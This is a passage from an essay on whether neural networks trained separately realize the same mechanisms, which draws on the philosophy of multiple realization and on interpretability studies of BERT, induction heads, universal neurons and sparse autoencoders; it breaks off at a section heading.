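Some philosophers think that many supposed cases of multiple realization fail for a more basic reason, which Shapiro presented as a dilemma in 2000. Realizers have to differ in properties that matter to the function, so a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not count as different realizations. But if realizers differ a great deal in those properties, Shapiro argued, they will share few interesting laws, and there will be little reason to count them as one kind. For example, all mousetraps can catch mice, but this is part of what it means to be a mousetrap rather than an empirical finding.

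Mark Couch's version, from 2004, is easier to test. A defender of multiple realization has to show that the realizers differ in type and that their functions are of the same type, and a critic can challenge either step. Couch's example is the octopus eye, which Putnam had described as similar in structure to the mammalian eye. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Couch pointed out that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Their functions are similar, but the argument against type identity requires them to be the same.

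Both steps are in doubt in a well-known experiment on ferrets. Researchers redirected the visual nerve fibres of developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see. This looked like vision with a new realizer, but the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the function was less similar than it first seemed. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex, as Polger (2024) notes in an encyclopedia entry on multiple realizability, so the mechanism was less different too.

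Weiskopf (2020) thinks these attacks fail. *The functional unity of special science kinds* uses comparisons between species, including examples from early vision, to argue that different mechanisms do converge on common functional properties, and that showing this doesn't require stretching the definitions of those properties. "Convergence" here means that different mechanisms have the same function, whereas interpretability researchers usually use the word to mean that the same mechanism is found again.

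A critic can also apply the dilemma too broadly. Almost any two mechanisms behave differently under some conditions, so a critic who counted every such difference as a difference in function would never have to accept a case of multiple realization. The radical thesis would then be false by definition, and no experiment on networks could test it. To avoid this, researchers need to decide which function they are asking about before they compare mechanisms.

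### A hundred copies of BERT

An experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how much depends on that choice. The researchers started from a single trained copy of BERT, a standard language model at the time, and trained it further in 100 separate runs on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

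On new pairs from the same collection, the models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This often works, but "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

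The models' scores on the whole group of sentences where this shortcut fails also varied widely, from 5% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, but the better models must have picked up something about sentence structure, because the same models scored between 93% and 98% on similar sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that merely guessed would have done badly on those too. Results on the other five broad groups of sentences in HANS were reasonably consistent across the runs.

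Later work sorted the models by how they handled these sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used syntax and did relatively well, and another that treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words and failed badly. The paper also cites evidence that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weight settings with low error, separated by settings with higher error.

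Whether this is multiple realization depends on which function we consider. If the function is to judge whether one English sentence implies another, the models do not share it, since some get the swapped sentences right much more often than others. Couch's second step therefore fails, and the differences in mechanism come with differences in what the models do. If the function is only to label pairs like those in MNLI, the models come close to sharing it, and syntax and word overlap look like relevantly different ways of performing it. This is a good candidate for multiple realization, though models that disagree on about 7% of the pairs do not perform exactly the same function.

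Neither reading gives much support to the radical thesis. On the first, there is no multiple realization, and on the second, there are two broad strategies among 100 models. Finer differences may well exist within each group, since the researchers sorted the models by their scores rather than their circuits. All 100 also started from the same trained copy of BERT, which probably made them more alike. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating BERT's original training for each run would increase the variation.

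Their explanation favours the many-realizers position in one respect. They suggested that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small accidents decided which one a model reached. Training data that covered more kinds of sentence might rule out some of these solutions. A network's mechanism may therefore vary more when its training doesn't determine what it should do in unfamiliar cases.

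### How rare genuine cases are

Polger and Shapiro's definition of multiple realization in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) includes the dilemma's demands. Two systems must perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to what the systems do alike. Differences that only explain why one system does the job worse don't count. The rewired ferrets fail this test because the change in their brains goes with poorer sight. The two groups of BERT models might pass it on MNLI, where relying on syntax and relying on shared words usually lead to the same label.

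Polger and Shapiro applied these standards to proposed examples from the brain and found that few met them. In 2012 they called multiple realization "a relatively rare phenomenon". Their count depends on how they describe a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2012 they denied that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects were a genuine example, but in the 2016 book they accepted one. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that their definition would probably exclude many cases of robustness, in which a living system keeps its function while its underlying mechanisms change.

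Polger and Shapiro argued that there are too few genuine cases of multiple realization to make identities between mental and neural kinds unworkable. They never claimed that there are none. Rarity would also be enough to defeat the radical thesis.

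## The argument that the answer depends on the level of description

Polger and Shapiro argued in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes are not a case of multiple realization, because they don't do the same thing in different ways under either a coarse or a fine description. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both kinds of eye do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely. When described finely, they respond to different ranges of light, so they do different things.

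On the level-relative position, a researcher who reports convergence and one who reports variety may both be right about the same pair of networks, because they may be describing them at different levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Marr's levels with a cash register. The register's task is addition, which it could do in decimal or binary, using gears or silicon chips. A mechanical register and an electronic one that both add in decimal share an algorithm despite their different hardware, while two electronic registers might have the same hardware even if one adds in decimal and the other in binary.

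### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realizability had seemed so plausible because philosophers describe mental states at a coarse grain, with little detail, and brain states at a fine grain. Putnam could attribute hunger to both octopuses and people because he ignored differences in how they look for food, what they will eat and when. He did not ignore differences between their brains in the same way. When the grains are mismatched like this, one mental state will almost always correspond to many brain states.

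Bechtel and Mundale proposed describing mental states and brain states at the same level of detail. If octopus hunger and human hunger count as one mental state, then the corresponding brain states, described just as coarsely, should count as one brain state. If the brain states count as different, the two kinds of hunger should too. Either way, mental states and brain states match one to one. They added that it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying in what respect.

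But psychology and neuroscience have no common scale for how fine-grained a description is. A researcher could adjust the psychological and neural descriptions until they matched, and the resulting identity would reflect those adjustments more than any discovery about brains.

Patricia Churchland suggested in 1986 that science might build new theories between the physiology of single neurons and cognitive psychology. At such a level, brains with enormously different microscopic structures might share a "neurofunctional" property for a given psychological state. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* quotes Chirimuuta making a similar point about living systems. A tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes, and a description of each bit of air would miss the shape. Cao agrees that such intermediate descriptions of the brain would be valuable, but is less confident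 that they exist. In a neural network, the obvious candidates for this intermediate level are features and algorithms.

### Swapped neurons and rotated spaces

A very small network shows why some intermediate level is necessary. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

*y = 3 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − x₁)*

ReLU is the rule described earlier, which turns negative totals into zero. We can swap the two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights.

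| | Weights into neuron 1 | Weights into neuron 2 | Weights to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Swapped | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2, 3 |

Every entry in the table changes, but the output stays the same for every input. For example, when the inputs are 5 and 1, the original neurons take the values 4 and 0, which gives 3 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 12, and the swapped neurons take the values 0 and 4, which gives 2 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 12. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! possible orders, so a layer of ten has 3,628,800.

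The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no finer description of their behaviour could separate them, yet their weights differ. Bechtel and Mundale's remedy therefore doesn't produce a one-to-one match here, even with the finest grain on both sides. Few people would call these different mechanisms, though, so a description that ignores the order of the neurons is better.

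Rotations can also change the weights without changing the computation. Suppose one part of a network produces the activations *h*, and the next part reads them with the weights *W*. If we rotate the activations by *R* and adjust the reading weights to undo the rotation, the result is the same:

*(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh*

This doesn't work where a layer applies ReLU to each neuron separately, because a rotation would mix the neurons before ReLU was applied. It does work in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds its output to, provided that the neighbouring weights absorb the scaling factors of the normalization steps.

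McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether separately trained transformers differ in just this way. The study covered several versions of a two-layer network that tracks nested brackets, with about 104,000 weights, and nine Pythia language models, with 70 million weights each. Within each group, the models were trained from different seeds. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that learn a dictionary of features. The encoder identifies which features a set of activations contains, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those features.

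An autoencoder trained on one network did worse on the others than always guessing the average activation. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of networks, using one batch of inputs. With the rotation, the autoencoder accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance in the bracket networks and 85% to 99% in the Pythia models, almost as much as in the network it was trained on. A rotation cannot stretch or bend the activations, so those of the two networks must have had nearly the same shape. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

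One of McCann's numbers is hard to reconcile with the rest. Even without a rotation, the decoders' feature directions matched closely across the Pythia seeds, with an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. But in a space of 512 dimensions, a random rotation turns almost any direction nearly perpendicular to its original position, so close matches should be rare. The matches may come from how autoencoders learn rather than from the networks. The successful reconstruction after rotation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these matches.

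Rotation doesn't explain every difference, though. McCann checked whether the effects of disabling each component in one bracket network predicted the effects in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below McCann's standard of 0.99. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what happens when a component is disabled, so these networks probably divide the work among their components somewhat differently, even though their representations match.

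### What it takes to implement an algorithm

To say that two networks share an algorithm, we need to know when a network implements one. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their answer on interventions. Roughly, if a network implements an algorithm, then changing a step of the algorithm and making the corresponding change inside the network should produce results that agree.

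Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

1. Set *B₁* to record whether the first pair matches.
2. Set *B₂* to record whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer "yes" if *B₁* and *B₂* agree, and "no" otherwise.

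Here is a simplified version of their network for the task, with each object coded as 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons compare the first pair and two compare the second:

- *u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)* and *u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)*
- *u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)* and *u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)*

Later neurons compute *y = |(u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄)|*, where *y* = 0 means "yes" and *y* = 1 means "no". Both neurons for a pair are 0 exactly when the pair matches, so *u₁* and *u₂* together correspond to *B₁*, and *u₃* and *u₄* to *B₂*.

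Give the network the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so *y* = 1 and the answer is "no". Now intervene on the algorithm by setting *B₂* to "match", which changes its answer to "yes". The corresponding intervention on the network replaces *u₃* and *u₄* with the values they would have for a matching pair, 0 and 0. Then *y* = 0, so the network's answer changes to "yes" as well. The general condition is that, for every permitted intervention *i* on the network *L*,

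*τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))*

Here *H* is the algorithm, *ω* turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and *τ* turns the network's state into the algorithm's. This condition is much stricter than requiring the same outputs for the same inputs. A table listing the right answer for each of the 16 possible inputs would always give the right output, but it has no intermediate step to intervene on.

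Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. In earlier work on a network trained for the same task, Geiger and other colleagues found no groups of neurons that played the roles of *B₁* and *B₂*, but they found both variables when they rotated the space of a hidden layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a "translation", a one-to-one change of coordinates, before grouping the network's parts into variables. On this definition, networks with different weights, or even different numbers of neurons, can implement exactly the same algorithm while the realizers of each step vary.

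### Shared content and different organisation

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar division in two models that write computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The study covered 58 concepts from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 in which its keyword appeared somewhere irrelevant, such as a comment. Wilam recorded which neurons were active across all the prompts of each kind, then measured what fraction of the neurons for a concept did not also respond to the bare keyword. (Wilam calls these sets of neurons circuits, although they don't include connections.)

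Qwen and DeepSeek largely agreed on which concepts had the most neurons of their own. The correlation between their rankings was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. But the signal specific to a concept peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, a gap that Wilam puts at 12 to 13 layers. The neuron sets also grew differently. For one group of Python keywords, Qwen showed a burst of activity at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek showed almost none before layer 10. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what the models represent but not for how they organise the computation.

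The evidence for shared content is weaker than this conclusion implies. Two models could both devote many neurons to imports and still represent them differently. The agreement may also come partly from the programming languages, because Wilam found that a concept gets more neurons of its own when its keyword is less ambiguous. The organisational difference is clearer, but the models differ in more than their random seeds, and Wilam notes that a comparison of two models can't isolate the cause. The layer gap is therefore weak evidence of how much networks trained in the same way vary.

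### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Researchers usually have to work out a network's algorithm before they can compare it with another's. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised a test that skips this step. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of abstraction, and they count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

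The test makes variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. It then checks whether each variant's internal representations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other model. If *s* is the number of times that the original is closer, over *n* rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

*1 − |s/n − 1|*

If a variant is always closer to its original, then *s* = 2*n* and the score is 0. If it is closer only half the time, then *s* = *n* and the score is 1, because the representations don't distinguish the two models' variants.

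Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01. The four sorting solutions are thus different algorithms at a fine level of description and versions of one algorithm at a coarser level, and the scores reflect both.

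They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Average scores were 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found one circuit in the two smaller GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. The families also differ in their training data, which could account for part of the gap in representations. Still, the results resemble what Kim expected of brains, with similar realizers within a kind of system and different ones between kinds.

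### Many explanations of one network

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues give reason to doubt this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A". They listed 56 such formulas that might fit in a network of this depth.

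The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to run every possible subnetwork by itself, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a series of logical operations in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interventions to test where in the network each might be implemented. This produced 159 perfect fits, including some for each algorithm.

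As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks had to learn more logical operations at once, up to about four. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The XOR network doesn't necessarily contain 45,000 mechanisms, because a subnetwork that gives the right answers when everything else is removed may contribute little to the intact network. But researchers' usual standards don't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit didn't either. They suggest that researchers might accept several explanations as long as each helps to predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations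 of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions.

That may be good enough for an engineer, but it creates a problem for both sides of the argument about realizers. If nothing settles which of two algorithms a network runs, nothing settles whether another network runs the same one. Someone who reports the same algorithm in ten networks may have used a test that many algorithms would pass, and someone who reports ten different circuits may just have picked a different valid circuit each time.

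Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated the second possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They drew the items from four frequency bands of words and word fragments, plus a mixed control. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

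The models seem to have used one mechanism for rare and common items, even though the circuits for different bands had different connections and the circuits for rare items were larger. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from one band could replace those from another. Even repeated searches within one band found different circuits, which suggests that the search picked among many interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism.

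To check that their methods could detect a difference where one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to switch between copying from the prompt and answering from memory. The methods detected the difference in six models where the researchers had already confirmed that the two rules used different components. On the copying task itself, the methods could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, or differences between features inside a component.

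Their result resolves part of the difficulty. Different circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms unless someone has tested whether the circuits are interchangeable. However, each comparison was within a single network. To swap activations between networks trained from different seeds, researchers would first have to align the networks' activation spaces, perhaps with a rotation like McCann's. Interchangeable circuits can also have more than one interpretation, so the test may show that the circuits share a mechanism without showing what it computes.

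### Whether a coarser description always finds sameness

Any two networks are the same under a coarse enough description. Two networks that perform a task perfectly behave the same way on it by definition, though their individual weights will almost always differ. The level-relative position would be empty if it consisted only of this observation, because it would fit every possible finding.

Causal abstraction doesn't remove the problem by itself. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues about networks that solve a task, are large enough, and have layers that lose almost no information. If any translation is allowed, however complicated, such a network implements every algorithm for its task. All such networks for the same task would therefore share all their algorithms, and convergence would be guaranteed before anyone examined them.

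For example, a circuit for the two-pairs task might check whether the first pair matches and then compute the final answer directly from all four inputs, with no step that checks the second pair. But we can define a variable that is true when the result for the first pair agrees with the final answer, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. With that definition, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. Many people would object that it doesn't really do so. To set the invented variable, we would have to rewire the circuit rather than change an activation.

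For one narrowly defined behaviour, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even such implementations, because they show how to control the system. They want more from an explanation that has to predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child really uses the three-step algorithm on shapes and faces, the child should also manage shapes and arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An artificial translation gives no reason to expect this. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in language models, variables found with linear translations helped to predict behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

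Restricting translations to linear ones, which include rotations, is therefore reasonable but can be too strict. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store an item's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation, and a linear translation can't separate the two. No single restriction will suit every network, but researchers can choose one before comparing networks, apply it to all of them, and test the resulting algorithm on inputs they did not use to find it.

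The description must also be one that a network could fail to fit while still doing the task. Sun and Toneva's comparison meets this condition, since all 600 of their networks do the task and the test still separates sorting from counting. The proposal that every network trained on modular addition uses one abstract algorithm must meet it too, because otherwise the algorithm might only restate the task.

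Even a well-tested shared algorithm would not refute Horgan's suspicion, because he explicitly meant variation "at the neurobiological level of description". The nearest equivalent to that level in a network is its neurons, weights and circuits. Some of the variation there disappears once we ignore the order of neurons and the rotation of the space, but the differences McCann found in the effects of disabling components remain.

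## Which features and circuits recur across networks

The search for recurring parts began with image classifiers, where researchers can often tell from pictures what a neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers gradually rotated images of curves, one neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron for the next angle grew.

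These curve detectors mainly combine simpler curve and line detectors from the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a simple detector to a full one, with one weight for each position where the simple detector might respond. If both detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore responds most when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Simple detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the response. To test this account, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

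Researchers have found curve detectors in four classifiers with different architectures, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The same four contain high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other, and probably help to locate the edges of objects against a blurred background. These detectors are in one way more persuasive evidence than the curve detectors, because the researchers hadn't expected such a feature and so weren't looking for it. But the comparison covers only features. The researchers analyzed the weights only in InceptionV1, and the other three networks might assemble their curve detectors differently.

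### Matching neurons one by one

Handpicked examples can't show how typical they are, but Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had already compared whole layers in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks modelled on AlexNet on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. Each network correctly classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of a separate set of images. The researchers then matched each neuron in one network to the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

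In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. The other convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, had a similar spread, and the fourth had the poorest matches on average. When Li and colleagues required each neuron to have a different match, some of the pairs became much worse. They suggested that networks may use different numbers of neurons to represent the same things. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, one of the six will have no good match, even if both networks represent the same range of faces.

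Further tests on groups of neurons supported this idea. The networks shared many small subspaces, meaning sets of directions that a few neurons cover together, but the individual neurons covering them differed. Some differences between networks therefore disappeared when the researchers compared groups instead of single neurons. The evidence was still mixed in 2015, because the networks shared a core of features but some rare features seemed to be learned by only certain networks.

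### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the circuit predicts "B". For example, a story might introduce a character called Mira Okonkwo and later mention "Mira" again. A model that has never met this character can still predict the surname by finding it earlier in the story. In a transformer, two attention heads in different layers do most of the work:

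1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. (A token is a word or word fragment.) At "B", it adds information about "A", so the activations there now encode both "this is B" and "A came before".
2. When the model reaches the second "A", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions that encode "A came before". That leads it to "B".
3. The induction head copies "B" to the output, which raises its score as the next token.

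The induction circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random ones. To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence twice in a row. During the repeat, they measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt without any change to the weights. The proposal covered large models as well as the two-layer models where researchers first traced the circuit, though the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The paper acknowledged that the term had loosely covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, so it defined induction heads more precisely by how they behave on repeated random sequences. Heads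 that meet this definition are easy to count, but they could still differ in how they work.

Later studies have found such heads in every model they examined. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models, and the top head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. Disabling the top head impaired copying. In the smallest Pythia model, however, disabling the block of ordinary neurons in the same layer did more damage (2.16 against 1.41 on the study's scale), so attention heads are only part of the mechanism.

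*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all the induction heads in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights reduced their predictions of artificial sequences to chance, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse when its induction heads were disabled but stayed above chance. This model may have a second way of doing the task, which would be a small-scale example of the variation within one system that Horgan suspected. Or it may have weaker induction heads that the researchers' criterion missed.

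### The same circuit in different places

Induction heads form in different places even when the training recipe is the same. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads three times. The runs began with the same random weights in those layers but differed in the starting values for the vocabulary, the order of the data and the rules for splitting text into tokens. Across the three runs, 12 of the 144 heads became induction heads, each in only one run.

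The researchers also built an induction circuit by hand in an otherwise random network, using a few statistics from a network trained on English text but copying none of its weights. After training on 30 million words, the network with the handmade circuit had a perplexity of 70.5 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 70.9 for networks that started with all the trained layers and 88.4 for those that started from random weights. At that stage, the handmade circuit gave the whole benefit of the earlier training.

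The induction head circuit recurs across networks, but its location varies. This is nearly the reverse of Aizawa's tailpipes, which have the same location in every car but differ in structure. As with the spare name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, a different position alone doesn't make a different realizer.

Two studies of very small transformers help to explain this combination. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a simplified transformer learns a minimal copying task, its weights can change in only 19 independent directions. In experiments, three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained several thousand three-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on a task that only an induction circuit could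 solve. Three induction circuits competed during training, and the starting weights determined which one won. These may be the same mechanism in different places, since three layers with one head each allow three possible pairs of heads.

### How typical induction heads are

Induction heads are famous because researchers keep finding them, so they may make attention heads in general look more uniform than they are. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared every head across 26 model designs. They trained the smaller designs 50 times each and the largest, with 12 layers, five times. For each head in one network, they recorded how it distributed its attention over 100 prompts, then found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other networks. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches, where 1 means identical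 patterns.

Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper networks and on longer prompts. In one eight-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Unstable heads were relatively more important to performance in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. It may also overstate how much the networks share, because many heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, so two heads with different functions can have similar patterns. The residual stream, to which all the heads add their outputs, had higher stability scores than the heads. But Bali and colleagues measured it with a method that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

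Their most useful result for the argument about realizers is that a common variant of the training procedure, which keeps weights smaller, made the heads in deeper networks substantially more alike while hardly changing the networks' performance. This favours the many-realizers position in one respect, because networks can perform equally well with more or less similar heads. It also means that the amount of variety in a set of networks depends partly on how engineers trained them and is not fixed by the task.

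### Universal neurons

Single neurons recur much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, recording every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other network, and subtracted the result:

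*excess correlation = average of (best match − best match after mixing)*

If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8, and 0.2 after mixing, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they said no threshold was principled. By this standard, about 1.3% of the neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 were universal (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 1.26% in a Pythia model and 4.16% in a small GPT-2.

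The universal neurons were few but usually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found neurons that respond most to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to medical text or to places in Canada. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training and that disabling them made the model's predictions significantly worse.

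A match rate of 1% to 5% between networks with the same architecture and training data is weaker support for the many-realizers position than it first appears, because the test counts only matches between individual neurons. It would miss a feature that two networks both represent but spread over different sets of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took the low figure as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

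They also found a regularity that doesn't depend on matching neurons. Some neurons raise the scores of a particular group of tokens, such as years, and others lower them. In all five copies of the medium-sized GPT-2, the first type became more common from about the middle layer onwards, then gave way to the second type near the end. Five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, showed largely the same pattern. So networks with few matching neurons can still perform similar functions in a similar order.

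### Separating the network from the tool

Sparse autoencoders, which McCann used, should avoid the problem with single neurons because their features can be directions that combine many neurons. But an autoencoder's training also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much this matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

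The researchers paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in both the encoder's and the decoder's weights. Only 42% of the features in a small Pythia model met this standard, and 30% did in Llama 3 8B, a larger model for which they used a larger dictionary. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average dictionary's features appeared in none of the others.

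Individual dictionaries miss some features that people can interpret. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had no close counterpart. Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older design, had found more than 90% of features shared, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that dictionaries of the older design share more features across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

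All of this disagreement comes from the tool, because the language model was the same. If two dictionaries of one network share 42% of their features, a similar figure for two separate networks would not be evidence that the networks differ. A comparison between networks is therefore informative only with a comparison within one network as a baseline. McCann's experiment avoided the problem by using one autoencoder on both networks after rotating the activations.

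*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) made both comparisons, using Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. Mamba processes text in order and stores information from earlier text in a fixed-size state that it updates as it goes. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of each model. They ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it best. They repeated the search with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

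| What Wang and colleagues compared with the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Autoencoders on a Pythia from another seed | 0.725 |
| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.681 |

With random autoencoders in place of Mamba's, the average correlation would almost never exceed 0.2. When only the autoencoder changes, the average falls 0.194 short of a perfect 1. Changing the language model's seed as well adds 0.081 to that shortfall, and changing the architecture adds another 0.044. By this rough estimate, the autoencoder accounts for about three-fifths of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba. However, correlations don't strictly add. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature more candidates to match and may have made the effect of architecture look smaller than it is.

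Simple features matched best. Features with correlations near 1 mostly represented a single word, part of a word or punctuation mark. More abstract features often had a partner in the other network with the same theme, but the two responded most strongly to different examples, which lowered their correlation. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation. A low correlation can therefore mean that a feature is missing from the other network, is complex, or is not meaningful.

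### A figure of 5%

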